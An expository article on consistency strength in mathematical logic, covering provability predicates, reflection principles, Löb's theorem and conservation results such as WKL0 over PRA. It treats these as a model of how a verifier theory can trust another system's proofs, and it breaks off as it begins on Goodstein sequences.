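# Consistency strength as a model of trust between a verifier and the system it verifies

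## Formal systems, consistency and what it means to trust a proof

Consistency strength ranks formal systems of mathematics. One system ranks above another when it can prove that the other never leads to a contradiction. The ranking grew out of two theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931, and logicians use it mainly to compare axioms for arithmetic and set theory. It also gives a precise form to a question about trust, which is when a verifier may accept a claim that another system has proved if the verifier has not followed the proof. The proof may be too long, for example, or it may start from axioms that the verifier does not share.

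A verifier can trust another system's proofs when that system is reliable, but it needs a reason to believe the system is reliable, and that reason will be an argument with premises of its own. Proof theory, the branch of logic that treats proofs as mathematical objects, studies the case where both parties reason in formal systems and "reliable" has a definition. In what follows, V is the theory in which the verifier reasons, and S is the theory of the system it examines.

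### How arithmetic describes proofs

A theory, or formal system, is a set of axioms that a computer can list, together with rules of proof that a computer can apply. A computer can therefore check a finished proof, even one that was very hard to find. Peano arithmetic, PA, is the standard theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms describe how successor, addition and multiplication behave, and include the principle of induction. Under induction, a property holds of every number if it holds of 0 and, whenever it holds of a number, also holds of the next. PA has one induction axiom for each property that a formula of arithmetic can express. Primitive recursive arithmetic, PRA, allows induction only for properties that a computer can check case by case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, logicians often use PRA as an unproblematic background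 for studying more controversial systems. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is far stronger than PA and more than sufficient for ordinary mathematics.

The axioms of PA are about numbers, not proofs. Gödel got round this by giving every formula, and every finite list of formulas, a code number, much as a computer stores a text file as a string of digits. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation with its code number. Any theory S has a provability predicate, a formula of arithmetic written Prov(S, φ), which is true of a formula φ exactly when some number codes a proof of φ in S. If S proves φ, even a modest theory V can prove Prov(S, φ), because one successful calculation settles it. If S does not prove φ, no such calculation exists, and V may be unable to settle whether S proves φ.

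The provability predicate lets us express the consistency of S as a sentence of arithmetic, Con(S), defined as "not Prov(S, 0 = 1)". Ruling out a proof of 0 = 1 is enough, because an inconsistent theory proves every formula.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a formula and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. A sound theory is consistent, because a formula and its negation cannot both be true. But a consistent theory may not be sound, because it can contain a false axiom and still never contradict itself.

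### Which claims consistency covers

What a verifier can conclude from Con(S) about a claim depends on the claim's logical form. Logicians sort sentences of arithmetic by how many times "for all" and "for some" alternate in front of a property that a computer can check in each case.

| Class | Form | Claim about a program |
|---|---|---|
| Π1 | for all n, a checkable fact holds | "It never outputs X": after n steps, for every n, X has not appeared |
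| Σ1 | some n has a checkable property | "It halts on this input": after some number n of steps, it has stopped |
| Π2 | for all n there is an m with a checkable property | "It answers every request": for each request n, an answer appears after some number m of steps |

To trust S's proof of a Π1 claim, the verifier V needs only the consistency of S. Suppose S contains basic arithmetic, is consistent, and proves that a program never outputs X. If the program did output X at step 5,000, S could also prove that by tracing the 5,000 steps, so S would be inconsistent. Therefore the program never outputs X. V can carry out this argument in a weak theory. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) gives the exact statement: a weak theory proves that the consistency of S is equivalent to the principle "if S proves φ, then φ" for a suitable class of universal sentences.

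Consistency alone does not justify trusting S when it proves that a program halts. If the claim is false, running the program will never contradict it, because each step shows only that the program has not stopped yet. To accept halting claims and other Σ1 claims from S, a verifier needs the stronger assumption that S proves no false Σ1 sentence, which logicians call Σ1-soundness. This assumption also justifies accepting Π2 claims. If S proves that a server answers every request, then for each particular request S proves that an answer arrives, which is a Σ1 claim and therefore true.

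V must be able to express such assumptions as axioms or theorems of its own, and here it meets an obstacle. "Everything S proves is true" is not a single sentence of arithmetic, because, as Alfred Tarski showed, no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Logicians use a scheme instead, a reflection principle with one instance for each formula. Local reflection for S consists of all sentences

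Prov(S, φ) → φ

where φ has no free variables. Uniform reflection allows a variable, and Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, writes it out in the form

for all n: Prov(S, φ(n)) → φ(n).

Local and uniform reflection differ when V has established that, for every n, S can prove that request n gets an answer. Local reflection lets V conclude this for each request separately, but only uniform reflection lets V conclude in one step that every request gets an answer. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) describes the uniform version as better behaved. Either scheme can also be restricted to a class of sentences. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) notes that uniform reflection for Σ1 formulas is true whenever S is Σ1-sound, and a single sentence can express it.

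Given a proof of φ in S, the verifier V can confirm Prov(S, φ) by calculation. To conclude φ itself without going through the content of the proof, V needs the reflection principle for φ.

### What a theory cannot prove about itself

The obvious candidate for a trustworthy S is V itself, or something just like it. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out even the weakest form of that trust. Let T be a theory such that

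- T is consistent;
- a computer can list the axioms of T;
- T contains enough arithmetic to reason about proofs (PRA, or something like it, is enough for the standard argument);
- the provability predicate in Con(T) satisfies the three conditions that follow below.

Then T does not prove Con(T).

The last hypothesis matters to anyone who relies on certificates. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser defined a variant of provability in which φ counts as provable if it has a proof and no proof with a smaller code number ends in the negation of φ. A consistent theory has exactly the same theorems under this definition as under the ordinary one. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that T can prove its own "consistency" in Rosser's sense, so a sentence can have the right truth value and still not express what the verifier wanted to know.

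Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives an example of a theory that is consistent but wrong. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so adding the negation of Con(PA) as an axiom produces no contradiction. The resulting theory proves that a program searching all PA proofs for a proof of 0 = 1 eventually halts, when in fact it runs forever. A verifier could safely accept this theory's proofs that a program never outputs X, but not its proofs that a program halts on a given input.

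Martin Löb found the sharper result. In current wording, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. Leon Henkin had asked in 1952 whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable, and Löb showed that it is in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955). He credits the general form of the theorem to a suggestion by the referee, who turned out to be Henkin.

The proof needs three facts about provability in T. Write □φ for Prov(T, φ). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the conditions for PA as follows, with T in place of PA:

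- (C1) If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- (C2) T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- (C3) T proves □A → □□A.

C1 holds because T can check any actual proof. C2 holds because chaining two proofs yields a proof, and C3 follows by carrying out the argument for C1 inside T. The proof also uses Gödel's diagonal lemma. For any property expressed by a formula of arithmetic, the lemma lets us construct a sentence that T proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Each line below is then a theorem of T.

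1. B ↔ (□B → φ). The diagonal lemma provides such a sentence B.
2. □(B → (□B → φ)). Apply C1 to the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. □B → □(□B → φ). Apply C2 to line 2.
4. □B → (□□B → □φ). Apply C2 again, inside line 3.
5. □B → □□B. This is C3.
6. □B → □φ. Combine lines 4 and 5.
7. □B → φ. Combine line 6 with the assumption □φ → φ.
8. B. Line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1.
9. □B. Apply C1 to line 8.
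10. φ. Combine lines 7 and 9.

The sentence B means "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Löb added a version in ordinary language, again at the referee's suggestion. It uses the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A", from which a short argument seems to prove any A. Replacing truth with provability removes the paradox, because line 7 then needs an assumption that T does not automatically prove.

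Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, the sentence □φ → φ is equivalent in T to "not □(0 = 1)", which is Con(T). So if T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent.

The result limits what a verifier V can guarantee about its own methods. If V has a proof of φ, it can simply assert φ. But for any claim φ about a program that V has not already proved, V cannot prove "if V proves φ, then φ is true." Agents that must approve a successor's reasoning before the successor has done any need this kind of guarantee.

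### Consistency strength

A theory can prove the consistency of some other theories. Simpson (2009), in *The Gödel Hierarchy and Reverse Mathematics*, places V above S when V proves Con(S). Hamkins (2022), in *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*, uses a looser relation, in which S is at or below V when a fixed base theory, such as PRA or PA, proves that Con(V) implies Con(S). Two theories are equiconsistent when the base theory proves the implication in both directions.

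If a consistent theory V extends the base theory and proves Con(S), then V is also strictly above S in Hamkins's ordering. Con(S) is a Π1 sentence, so if V proves it and is consistent, it is true. The base theory can formalize this argument, so it proves that Con(V) implies Con(S). If it also proved that Con(S) implies Con(V), then V, which proves Con(S), would prove Con(V), contradicting Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. By the same reasoning, V cannot prove the consistency of any theory at its own level or higher.

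A few well-known theories form a ladder:

| Theory | What it adds | Why it proves the theory before it consistent |
|---|---|---|
| PRA | functions that a program computes with loops of preset length | |
| PA | induction for every formula of arithmetic | the added induction covers a consistency proof for PRA |
| Second-order arithmetic | sets of numbers | it can form the set of true sentences of arithmetic and show that every theorem of PA belongs to it |
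| ZFC | sets of all kinds | it contains the collection of all sets of numbers, in which the axioms of second-order arithmetic hold |
| ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal | an infinite size that the set-building operations of ZFC never reach from below | the sets below that size satisfy all the axioms of ZFC |

In each of the last three steps, the higher theory can describe a structure in which the lower theory's axioms are true, and axioms that are true in some structure cannot lead to a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence and Large Cardinals* follows this pattern upward through much larger cardinals. PA does not appear in Simpson's table, which lists ACA0 at that height. But *Characterizations of ordinal analysis* (2022) notes that ACA0 is conservative over PA, which means that ACA0 proves no statement about numbers alone that PA does not. Con(PRA) is such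 a statement, so PA proves it as well.

A theory's rank in consistency strength does not measure its reliability. PA with the negation of Con(PA) added, the theory that is wrong about whether a program halts, is equiconsistent with PA, and Hamkins lists it as an example of an addition that does not increase strength. A higher rank is, if anything, a reason for caution, because a stronger theory assumes more and so has more ways to fail. Simpson's readings of "higher" include "more abstract" and "less surely consistent".

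Some pairs of theories also cannot be ranked by consistency strength. Hamkins constructs a sentence η such that, over PA, the consistency of PA with η does not imply the consistency of PA with the negation of η, or vice versa. There are infinite sequences of consistent theories, each strictly weaker than the one before. The standard examples all depend on self-referential sentences that nobody would adopt as axioms for any other purpose, while the theories mathematicians use seem to be linearly ordered. Harvey Friedman called this "one of the great mysteries" of the foundations of mathematics. Walsh explains that nobody has proved it because there is no definition of a "natural" theory. Hamkins is sceptical that natural theories are linearly ordered, and offers cautious ways of listing the axioms of ZFC as nearly natural counterexamples.

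Pakhomov and Lazar (2026) prove, in *A Reflection Calculus for Bar Induction and the Linearity of Consistency Strength*, that consistency strength puts one substantial family of theories in a linear order with no infinite descent. The family consists of the theories that can be built from ACA0 by finite combinations of reflection principles and related operations, and it runs up to a theory called Bar Induction, which is well beyond PA. They leave open how many of the theories in that range that mathematicians would call natural belong to the family. For verifiers, the result means that two reasoners whose theories come from ordinary mathematics will probably be comparable, but two with arbitrary theories may not be.

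### Ordinals and ε0

Ordinals measure how far apart two rungs are and also provide a different kind of certificate. An ordinal gives a position in an orderly list, which may continue after infinitely many entries. The first ordinal after all the finite ones (0, 1, 2 and so on) is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. If all the even numbers are listed in order, followed by all the odd ones, then 1 is at position ω, 3 is at position ω + 1, and the whole list has length ω + ω, or ω·2. Larger ordinals include ω·3, ω² (ω copies of ω, end to end), ω³, ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The first ordinal beyond every such tower of powers is ε0, the least solution of ω^x = x.

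All ordinals below ε0, even the infinite ones, have finite names, such as ω^(ω+1) + ω²·3 + 5. We compare two names starting with their largest terms, as we compare decimal numbers starting with their leading digits. A theory of arithmetic can therefore work with the names by coding them as numbers.

No sequence of ordinals descends forever. From ω, the first step down must land on a finite number, perhaps a million, and after that at most a million steps remain. From ω·2, the first step might land on ω + 1,000. At most a thousand more steps lead to ω, and the next step must land on a finite number. From ω², the first step lands on something like ω·7 + 1,000. Each time the finite part runs out, the next step removes at least one copy of ω and can introduce a new finite part of any size, but this can happen at most seven times. Repeating the argument proves this for ω³, then ω^ω, then each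 higher tower. It also holds for ε0, because the first step down from ε0 lands below some tower.

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent if there is no infinite descending sequence of ordinals below ε0. Walsh reports that nearly everyone regards the proof's other principles as finitary. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA therefore cannot prove the principle about ε0. Proof theorists have since assigned ordinals to many other theories to measure their strength.

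### Theories as reasoners

In the ladder as a model of trust, each theory represents a reasoner who believes what the theory proves. The verifier trusts S on a class of sentences if V proves a reflection principle for S that covers that class. If V proves Con(S), the verifier can accept claims such as "never outputs X" from S. To accept "halts on this input" or "answers every request", it needs reflection for Σ1 sentences. The reasoners' ranks on the ladder then determine which of them can certify which others.

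Consistency strength models ordinary trust poorly in some respects. People rely on experts who know more than they do and on colleagues who know about as much, whereas V cannot prove the consistency of any S at or above its own rank. Where a certificate does exist, its value depends on what a person already accepts. Someone who doubts ZFC will get little reassurance from a consistency proof that assumes ZFC and an inaccessible cardinal. Gentzen's proof is more informative because it does not assume all of PA. PRA together with the principle about ε0 ranks above PA, as any theory that certifies PA must, but it has one principle about descending sequences in place of most of PA's induction axioms. A person could therefore accept the certificate without first accepting PA.

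## What a weaker verifier can certify about a richer system

If V proves Con(S), then V can accept every Π1 theorem of S, even when V regards some axioms of S as false. The earlier argument traced one program for 5,000 steps. V needs one version that covers every program and every step count, since a false claim could fail at any step. *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* (Kolmakov, 2019) states the fact that makes this possible, called provable Σ1-completeness. Elementary arithmetic, a theory weaker than PRA, proves that whenever a Σ1 formula holds of a number, S proves that it does. This requires only that S include elementary arithmetic.

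Suppose that S proves "for all n, ψ(n)", where ψ is a checkable property, and that ψ(k) fails for some number k. By provable Σ1-completeness, S proves that ψ(k) fails. But S also proves ψ(k), so it is inconsistent, contrary to Con(S). Because k is a variable throughout, V can prove that ψ(n) holds for every n in a single proof. The proof uses only the assumptions that the axioms of S include some arithmetic and are consistent.

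### A server that never answers

But Con(S) does not justify V in accepting halting claims from S. For a counterexample, let S be PA + ¬Con(PA), the consistent but wrong theory introduced earlier, and let V be ZFC. ZFC proves Con(PA), and by carrying out the proof of Gödel's second theorem it also proves Con(S). Now consider a server that responds to any request by searching through all PA proofs for a proof of 0 = 1 and returning the first one it finds. S proves that the search halts, so it also proves the Π2 claim that the server answers every request. ZFC proves that the server never answers any request. Adding a rule to ZFC for accepting Σ1 or Π2 claims from any theory it proves consistent would therefore make ZFC inconsistent.

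Asking S for more detail would not expose the error quickly. For each particular number k, S also proves that the search has not halted by step k, because this is true and can be checked by calculation. So S proves that the search halts at some step and also rules out each step individually, yet no finite set of these theorems is contradictory. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino use the set-theoretic version of this example to compare the proof assistant Lean with ZFC. They note that ZFC and ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) are equiconsistent, but a proof in the second would hardly persuade anyone that its conclusion was true.

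A verifier V that has only Con(S) can still certify that a server answers every request if S proves that the server meets a suitable deadline. "It answers every request" is a Π2 claim, but "it answers request n within 2ⁿ steps, for every n" is Π1, because for each n a computer can run the server for 2ⁿ steps and check whether it has answered. V can accept S's proof of the Π1 claim, which implies the Π2 claim. Any other deadline works if V can prove that the deadline is computable for every n. PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, so it proves no such deadline for the server that searches for contradictions in PA.

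### Stronger reflection principles

When no deadline is available, V needs uniform reflection for Σ1 formulas, which also covers Π2 claims. Kolmakov gives the general rule that uniform reflection for Σn formulas is equivalent to uniform reflection for Πn+1 formulas.

| What V proves about S | Claims V can accept from S | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Con(S) | Π1 | "It never outputs X" |
| Uniform reflection for Σ1 formulas | Σ1 and Π2 | "It answers every request" |
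| Uniform reflection for Σ2 formulas | Σ2 and Π3 | "For each user, there is a time after which it never locks that user out" |
| Uniform reflection for all formulas | every sentence of arithmetic | all of these |

*The Reduction Property Revisited* (Pona and Joosten, 2019) describes the same ladder in terms of consistency. Uniform reflection for Σn formulas is equivalent to the statement that S remains consistent when we add every true Πn sentence to its axioms. PA + ¬Con(PA) fails this test at n = 1 because Con(PA) is a true Π1 sentence that contradicts the axiom ¬Con(PA).

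This description also shows why the second row requires more than the first. Let V be PA + Con(PA), and let S be PA. V proves Con(S), so it can accept "never outputs X" when PA proves it. Suppose V could also prove uniform reflection for Σ1 formulas. Then V would prove that PA is consistent together with every true Π1 sentence. Con(PA) is a Π1 sentence and an axiom of V, so V would prove the consistency of PA + Con(PA), which is V itself, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out.

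A verifier that ranks well above S usually proves more than Con(S). For example, ZFC proves that PA is consistent by showing that the axioms of PA, and so all its theorems, hold of the natural numbers. ZFC therefore proves reflection for PA in all four rows. An assurance of consistency given without a reason covers only the first row.

### Relative consistency

All of these certificates require V to rank above S. When it does not, V can sometimes still prove that S is consistent if some more familiar theory T is. The best-known example concerns the axiom of choice, which says that for any collection of non-empty, non-overlapping sets, some set contains exactly one element from each. ZF is set theory without this axiom, and ZFC is ZF with the axiom added. In a 1940 monograph, Gödel showed that if ZF is consistent, so is ZFC, even with the continuum hypothesis added. This hypothesis says that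 no set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers.

Paulson (2002) presents the argument in *The relative consistency of the axiom of choice* as a procedure for converting proofs. Gödel defined the collection L of constructible sets in stages, admitting at each stage only the sets that a formula can define from earlier ones. Any sentence of set theory can be restricted to L by making every "for all sets" and "for some set" in it range only over sets in L. ZF proves the restricted form of each of its own axioms and of "every set is constructible". The assumption that every set is constructible implies both the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis.

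Suppose someone found a contradiction in ZFC with the continuum hypothesis. The proof would use finitely many axioms. Replacing each axiom with its restricted form and adjusting the steps in between would give a proof of a contradiction in ZF. This procedure only rearranges symbols, so even PRA, a weak theory that does not assume any infinite set exists, can prove that it works.

Paulson used the proof assistant Isabelle/ZF to check the set-theoretic part of this, that L satisfies the axioms. He left the conversion of proofs as an informal argument, because checking it would have required formalizing proofs in set theory as objects in their own right. The conditional "if ZF is consistent, so is ZFC" therefore depends on both the checked theorems and a page of informal reasoning.

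In 1963 Paul Cohen invented forcing and used it to show that ZFC with the negation of the continuum hypothesis is also consistent if ZF is. So anyone who accepts that ZF is consistent can accept any Π1 claim proved in ZFC with either the hypothesis or its negation, such as the claim that a program never outputs X, even though one of the two theories must be wrong about the continuum hypothesis.

Besides showing consistency, Gödel's conversion turns ZFC proofs of claims about programs into ZF proofs of the same claims. L contains all the natural numbers, and arithmetic works the same in L as outside it, so restricting a sentence of arithmetic to L does not change its meaning. If ZFC proves that a server answers every request, for example, the verifier can get a proof in ZF and does not have to decide whether the axiom of choice is true.

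### Conservation: WKL0 over PRA

A theory S is conservative over V for a class of sentences if V already proves every sentence in that class that S proves. S may prove many other things, which V may be unable to express. A theory can be conservative for one class but not for another. PA + ¬Con(PA), for example, is conservative over PA for Π1 sentences, though it proves a false Σ1 sentence that PA does not.

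David Hilbert wanted a result of this kind for all of mathematics. In the 1920s he proposed to justify reasoning about infinite objects by finitary means, first through consistency proofs and later through conservation. *From foundations to applications* (Eastaugh, 2026) explains conservation using Hermann Weyl's comparison with physics, in which sentences about infinite sets resemble the theoretical part of a physical theory and finitary sentences resemble reports of observations. A good theory should imply no "observation" that direct checking could not confirm. Gödel's theorems showed that the programme could not fully succeed, but parts of it have, and the standard example is the theory WKL0.

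WKL0 talks about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. It has three main ingredients beyond basic arithmetic:

- induction for Σ1 formulas;
- an axiom scheme saying that every set whose membership a computer can decide exists;
- weak König's lemma, which says that every infinite tree made of finite sequences of 0s and 1s contains an infinite path.

The first two, with basic arithmetic, form a theory called RCA0. Weak König's lemma adds sets that no program can compute, because Stephen Kleene constructed an infinite tree that a computer can generate but whose infinite paths no computer can follow. These sets let WKL0 prove a good deal of ordinary analysis and logic, including a version of the Heine–Borel theorem (if a sequence of open intervals covers the interval from 0 to 1, finitely many of them already do) and Gödel's completeness theorem for first-order logic.

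WKL0 proves no Π2 sentence that PRA does not. The proof has two stages. In one, Leo Harrington showed that adding weak König's lemma to RCA0 yields no new theorems about numbers. Suppose RCA0 does not prove some sentence φ of arithmetic. Then there is a countable structure in which the axioms of RCA0 hold and φ fails. Harrington's method adds paths through the structure's infinite trees, one after another, without adding new numbers and while preserving induction. The final structure satisfies WKL0, and φ still fails there because the numbers are the same. Hence WKL0 does not prove φ either. In the other stage, Charles Parsons (1970) and Harvey Friedman (1976) showed that PRA proves every Π2 sentence that RCA0 proves.

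When PRA proves that a server answers every request, the proof also gives a deadline for each answer, computable by a program that fixes the length of each loop before the loop starts. PRA proves every statement of this form that WKL0 proves, so a WKL0 proof also guarantees such a deadline, even if it uses uncomputable sets.

Simpson presented this in 1988 as a partial realization of Hilbert's programme. He relied on William Tait's thesis that PRA formalizes exactly finitary reasoning. According to *Computational reverse mathematics and foundational analysis* (2018), any theorem of WKL0 may then serve as a lemma in the proof of a finitary result. Eastaugh notes that Tait's thesis has broad but not universal support. Georg Kreisel thought that finitary reasoning extends as far as PA, while Mihai Ganea thought that it is weaker than PRA.

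The list of usable lemmas has grown since. By Ramsey's theorem for pairs, if we colour every pair of natural numbers red or blue, some infinite set of numbers has all its pairs in one colour. *The proof-theoretic strength of Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colors* (2016) shows that adding this theorem to WKL0 yields no new Π2 theorems. *Lévy-Montague reflection is Π¹₁-conservative over WKL0* (2026) shows the same for a principle adapted from set theory.

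### What conservation leaves unproved

The weaker verifier can sometimes prove the conservation result itself. In 1985, Wilfried Sieg constructed a program that turns any WKL0 proof of a Π2 sentence into a PRA proof of the same sentence. The program uses only loops whose length is fixed before they start, so a verifier can reason about it in PRA. Such a verifier can therefore accept a WKL0 proof of a Π2 sentence, run Sieg's program on it and check the resulting PRA proof line by line.

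It is tempting to conclude that the verifier has certified WKL0. John Burgess objected in 2010 that it has not, and Eastaugh sets out the reason. For a Π1 sentence φ, the verifier can prove

Prov(WKL0, φ) → Prov(PRA, φ).

To certify WKL0 as a source of Π1 claims, it would need to prove

Prov(WKL0, φ) → φ,

and the missing step is Prov(PRA, φ) → φ. With 0 = 1 in place of φ, that step is Con(PRA), which PRA does not prove. So the verifier can turn each WKL0 proof into one it accepts, as the proofs arrive, but it cannot prove in advance that every Π1 theorem of WKL0 will be true. Someone outside the finitary standpoint, who accepts that PRA is sound, can draw the general conclusion without difficulty.

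A mathematician who wants to use the Heine–Borel theorem as a lemma may only need to convert proofs case by case. A verifier that has to approve a program before the program has produced any proofs can't do this, because there is nothing to convert yet. It would need the general statement, which it cannot prove.

### ACA0 over PA

The theory ACA0 has a set for every property that a formula of arithmetic can express, where the formula may refer to sets already given. Its induction axiom applies to sets. According to *Gauging the strength of Ramsey's theorem for pairs*, ACA0 proves all of first-year university analysis and Ramsey's theorem for pairs, triples and larger groups. Yet PA also proves every statement about numbers alone that ACA0 proves.

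The argument from structures is easier here than for WKL0. Suppose PA does not prove φ. Then some structure satisfies the axioms of PA but not φ. Let the "sets" be all the collections of its numbers that a formula of arithmetic can define, where the formula may mention particular numbers. The set axioms of ACA0 hold because of how we chose the sets. Induction for a set holds because PA has an induction axiom for the formula that defines the set. The numbers are unchanged, so φ still fails, and ACA0 does not prove it.

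This argument shows that a PA proof exists but gives no useful method for writing it down. *Classical Predicative Logic-Enriched Type Theories* (2009) mentions a second kind of argument, based on Joseph Shoenfield's work, that operates on the proofs themselves. We can extract a conversion procedure like Sieg's from it. Both methods also apply to Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB), which extends ZFC with classes too large to be sets and proves nothing new about sets.

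### How long the converted proofs are

A conversion procedure is practical only if its output is short enough to check. Logicians use speed-up to measure how much longer proofs must be in one theory than in another. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (Daoud and Pakhomov, 2026) adopts a definition in which T has f-speed-up over U if some sequence of sentences, provable in both theories, meets two conditions. The lengths of the shortest T-proofs must grow without limit, and for all but finitely many of the sentences, every U-proof must have at least f(m) symbols, where m is the number of symbols in the sentence's shortest T-proof.

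Gödel announced the first result in 1936. His theorem concerns a hierarchy of systems that extend arithmetic with sets of numbers, then with sets of sets of numbers, and so on. Each system has f-speed-up over the one below it for every computable function f. Cavagnetto notes in *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture* that Gödel gave no proof and that Rohit Parikh, Jan Krajíček and Samuel Buss later supplied proofs.

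Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971 that the effect is almost universal. Pavel Pudlák gives their proof in his survey *The Lengths of Proofs*. Let T be a theory that contains basic arithmetic, and α a sentence that T does not prove. Suppose a computable function bounded how much longer proofs are in T than in T + α. For any sentence φ, T + ¬α proves φ exactly when T proves "α or φ". This disjunction has a very short proof in T + α, because α is an axiom. If T also proved it, T would have a proof no longer than a bound we could calculate, so we could find out whether T proves it by searching every proof up to that length. This would give us an algorithm for deciding what T + ¬α proves. But T + ¬α is consistent, because T does not prove α, and no consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic has such an algorithm.

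The disjunctions in that argument mention α, so we can infer little from them about how much proofs lengthen under conservation, where the sentences of interest do not mention the extra axioms. The growth there is smaller, though still enormous. Pudlák proved in 1986 that GB has speed-up over ZFC, and ACA0 over PA, at the rate of a tower of exponentials. Pakhomov (2020), in *Speedups for elementary geometry and Presburger arithmetic*, writes the rate as exp\*(x^ε) for some ε > 0, where exp\*(0) = 1 and exp\*(x + 1) = 2^exp\*(x). The values of exp\* begin 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and the next has almost 20,000 digits. For GB, according to Pudlák's survey, the tower's height is proportional to the square root of the length of the original proof. Robert Solovay proved a matching upper bound. The sentences that force this growth are finite consistency statements, meaning statements that ZFC has no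 proof of a contradiction below a certain length.

When a WKL0 proof is converted into a PRA proof, nearly all the increase in length comes from removing Σ1 induction, and little comes from removing the uncomputable sets. IΣ1 is PA with induction restricted to Σ1 formulas, which is the part of RCA0 that concerns only numbers. Patrick Caldon and Aleksandar Ignjatović showed in *On Mathematical Instrumentalism* (2005) that IΣ1 has super-exponential speed-up over PRA, while theories like WKL0 that formalize powerful mathematical principles have only polynomial speed-up over IΣ1. A verifier willing to adopt IΣ1 instead of PRA could therefore convert WKL0 proofs about numbers with only a modest increase in length. It would gain no new Π2 theorems, and it still could not prove Con(PRA).

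*A non-speedup result for the chain-antichain principle over a weak base theory* (2025) describes a common pattern for conservative theories. When proofs are converted into proofs in the weaker theory, either they become at most polynomially longer, or no fixed number of nested exponentials limits their length. Kołodziejczyk and Sun (2026), in *The cohesive and stable Ramsey theorems and proof size*, show that two closely related principles can differ in this way. Both are weakened forms of Ramsey's theorem for pairs, added to a base theory with less induction than RCA0. The "cohesive" form shortens some proofs by more than any fixed number of exponentials, even proofs of Π1 sentences, while the "stable" form gives at most a polynomial saving for a much wider class of sentences.

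Daoud and Pakhomov found growth between these extremes in a simpler setting. They compare two sets of axioms for the arithmetic of addition that prove exactly the same sentences. One set has induction. The other has a separate axiom for each prime p, saying that every number leaves a remainder from 0 to p − 1 when divided by p. One sentence that both sets prove says that every number can be divided, with remainder, by every positive number up to 2^(2ⁿ). With induction, it has a proof whose length is polynomial in n. Any proof from the second set must use the axiom for some prime p larger than 2^(2ⁿ⁻¹), and that axiom has more than p symbols because it lists the possible remainders. A verifier that rejects induction therefore has to read this list, which induction replaces with one general principle.

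Burgess's objection matters in practice because converted proofs can be very long. Suppose a WKL0 proof of "this program never outputs X" is short, but the PRA version would be longer than any computer could store. The verifier can still give a short proof that the PRA proof exists. But to conclude that the program never outputs X, it must either write out the PRA proof or assume that what PRA proves is true. Pudlák's survey shows how much such an assumption can shorten proofs. For a suitable theory T, some sentences have only astronomically long proofs in T but very short proofs in T + Con(T), and T has a short proof that each of them is provable in T. So a verifier might have good practical reasons to add Con(T) to its axioms, but no proof in T will justify the addition.

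### Richer theories and stronger theories

WKL0 is richer than PRA, since it covers more objects and has more axioms, but it is not stronger, because the two are equiconsistent. The same is true of ACA0 compared with PA, and of ZFC with the continuum hypothesis compared with ZF. ZFC is both richer and stronger than PA. When a system S includes the axioms of its verifier V, what V can prove about S depends on whether S is stronger than V or only richer.

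In either case V can prove that Con(S) implies Con(V), because S contains all of V's axioms. S therefore ranks at or above V in consistency strength, and by Gödel's theorem V cannot prove Con(S). Nor can V prove any of the reflection principles in the table above, since each of them implies Con(S). Löb's theorem further shows that V can prove a single instance of reflection, "if S proves φ, then φ", only if V also proves φ itself. V can prove that S proves everything V proves, so from that instance V can derive "if V proves φ, then φ", and by Löb's theorem V then proves φ.

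What remains possible depends on whether S is stronger as well as richer.

| | S richer, equally strong (V = PRA, S = WKL0) | S stronger (V = PA, S = ZFC) |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that S proves a given φ | yes | yes |
| Prove Con(S) | no | no |
| Prove that Con(V) implies Con(S) | yes | no |
| Convert every S-proof of a Π1 claim into a V-proof | yes | no |

The "yes" entries in the last two rows are specific to WKL0 and similar examples, and each needs its own proof. The "no" entries in the right-hand column hold whenever S is consistent, includes V and proves Con(V). If V proved that Con(V) implies Con(S), then S would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Conversion fails even for Π1 claims because Con(V) is a Π1 sentence that S proves and V does not.

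All of this assumes that V proves the implication from Con(S) to Con(V). A theory can lack many of the axioms of S and still have greater consistency strength. Gentzen's proof shows this for PRA with transfinite induction up to ε0, which proves Con(PA). PA has no such advantage over ZFC. It can confirm that ZFC proves Con(PA) by checking the proof line by line. For any fixed length, PA can also prove that no PA proof of that length ends in 0 = 1, by checking each one, but it cannot prove that this holds for every length.

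## Goodstein sequences, where every case is provable but the general claim is not

For any given length, PA can prove that none of its proofs of that length contains a contradiction, but it cannot prove this for all lengths. Goodstein sequences, which the English logician Reuben Goodstein introduced in 1944, show the same gap in a statement about ordinary arithmetic rather than about proofs. For any particular starting number, PA can prove that the sequence ends. It can even prove that it has such a proof for every starting number, but it cannot prove that all the sequences end.

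### How the sequences run

To write a number in hereditary base 2, first write it as a sum of powers of 2. Then write the exponents as sums of powers of 2, and continue with the exponents of those exponents until nothing larger than 2 appears. Kirby and Paris (1982), in *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic*, use the example

266 = 2^8 + 2^3 + 2 = 2^(2^(2+1)) + 2^(2+1) + 2.

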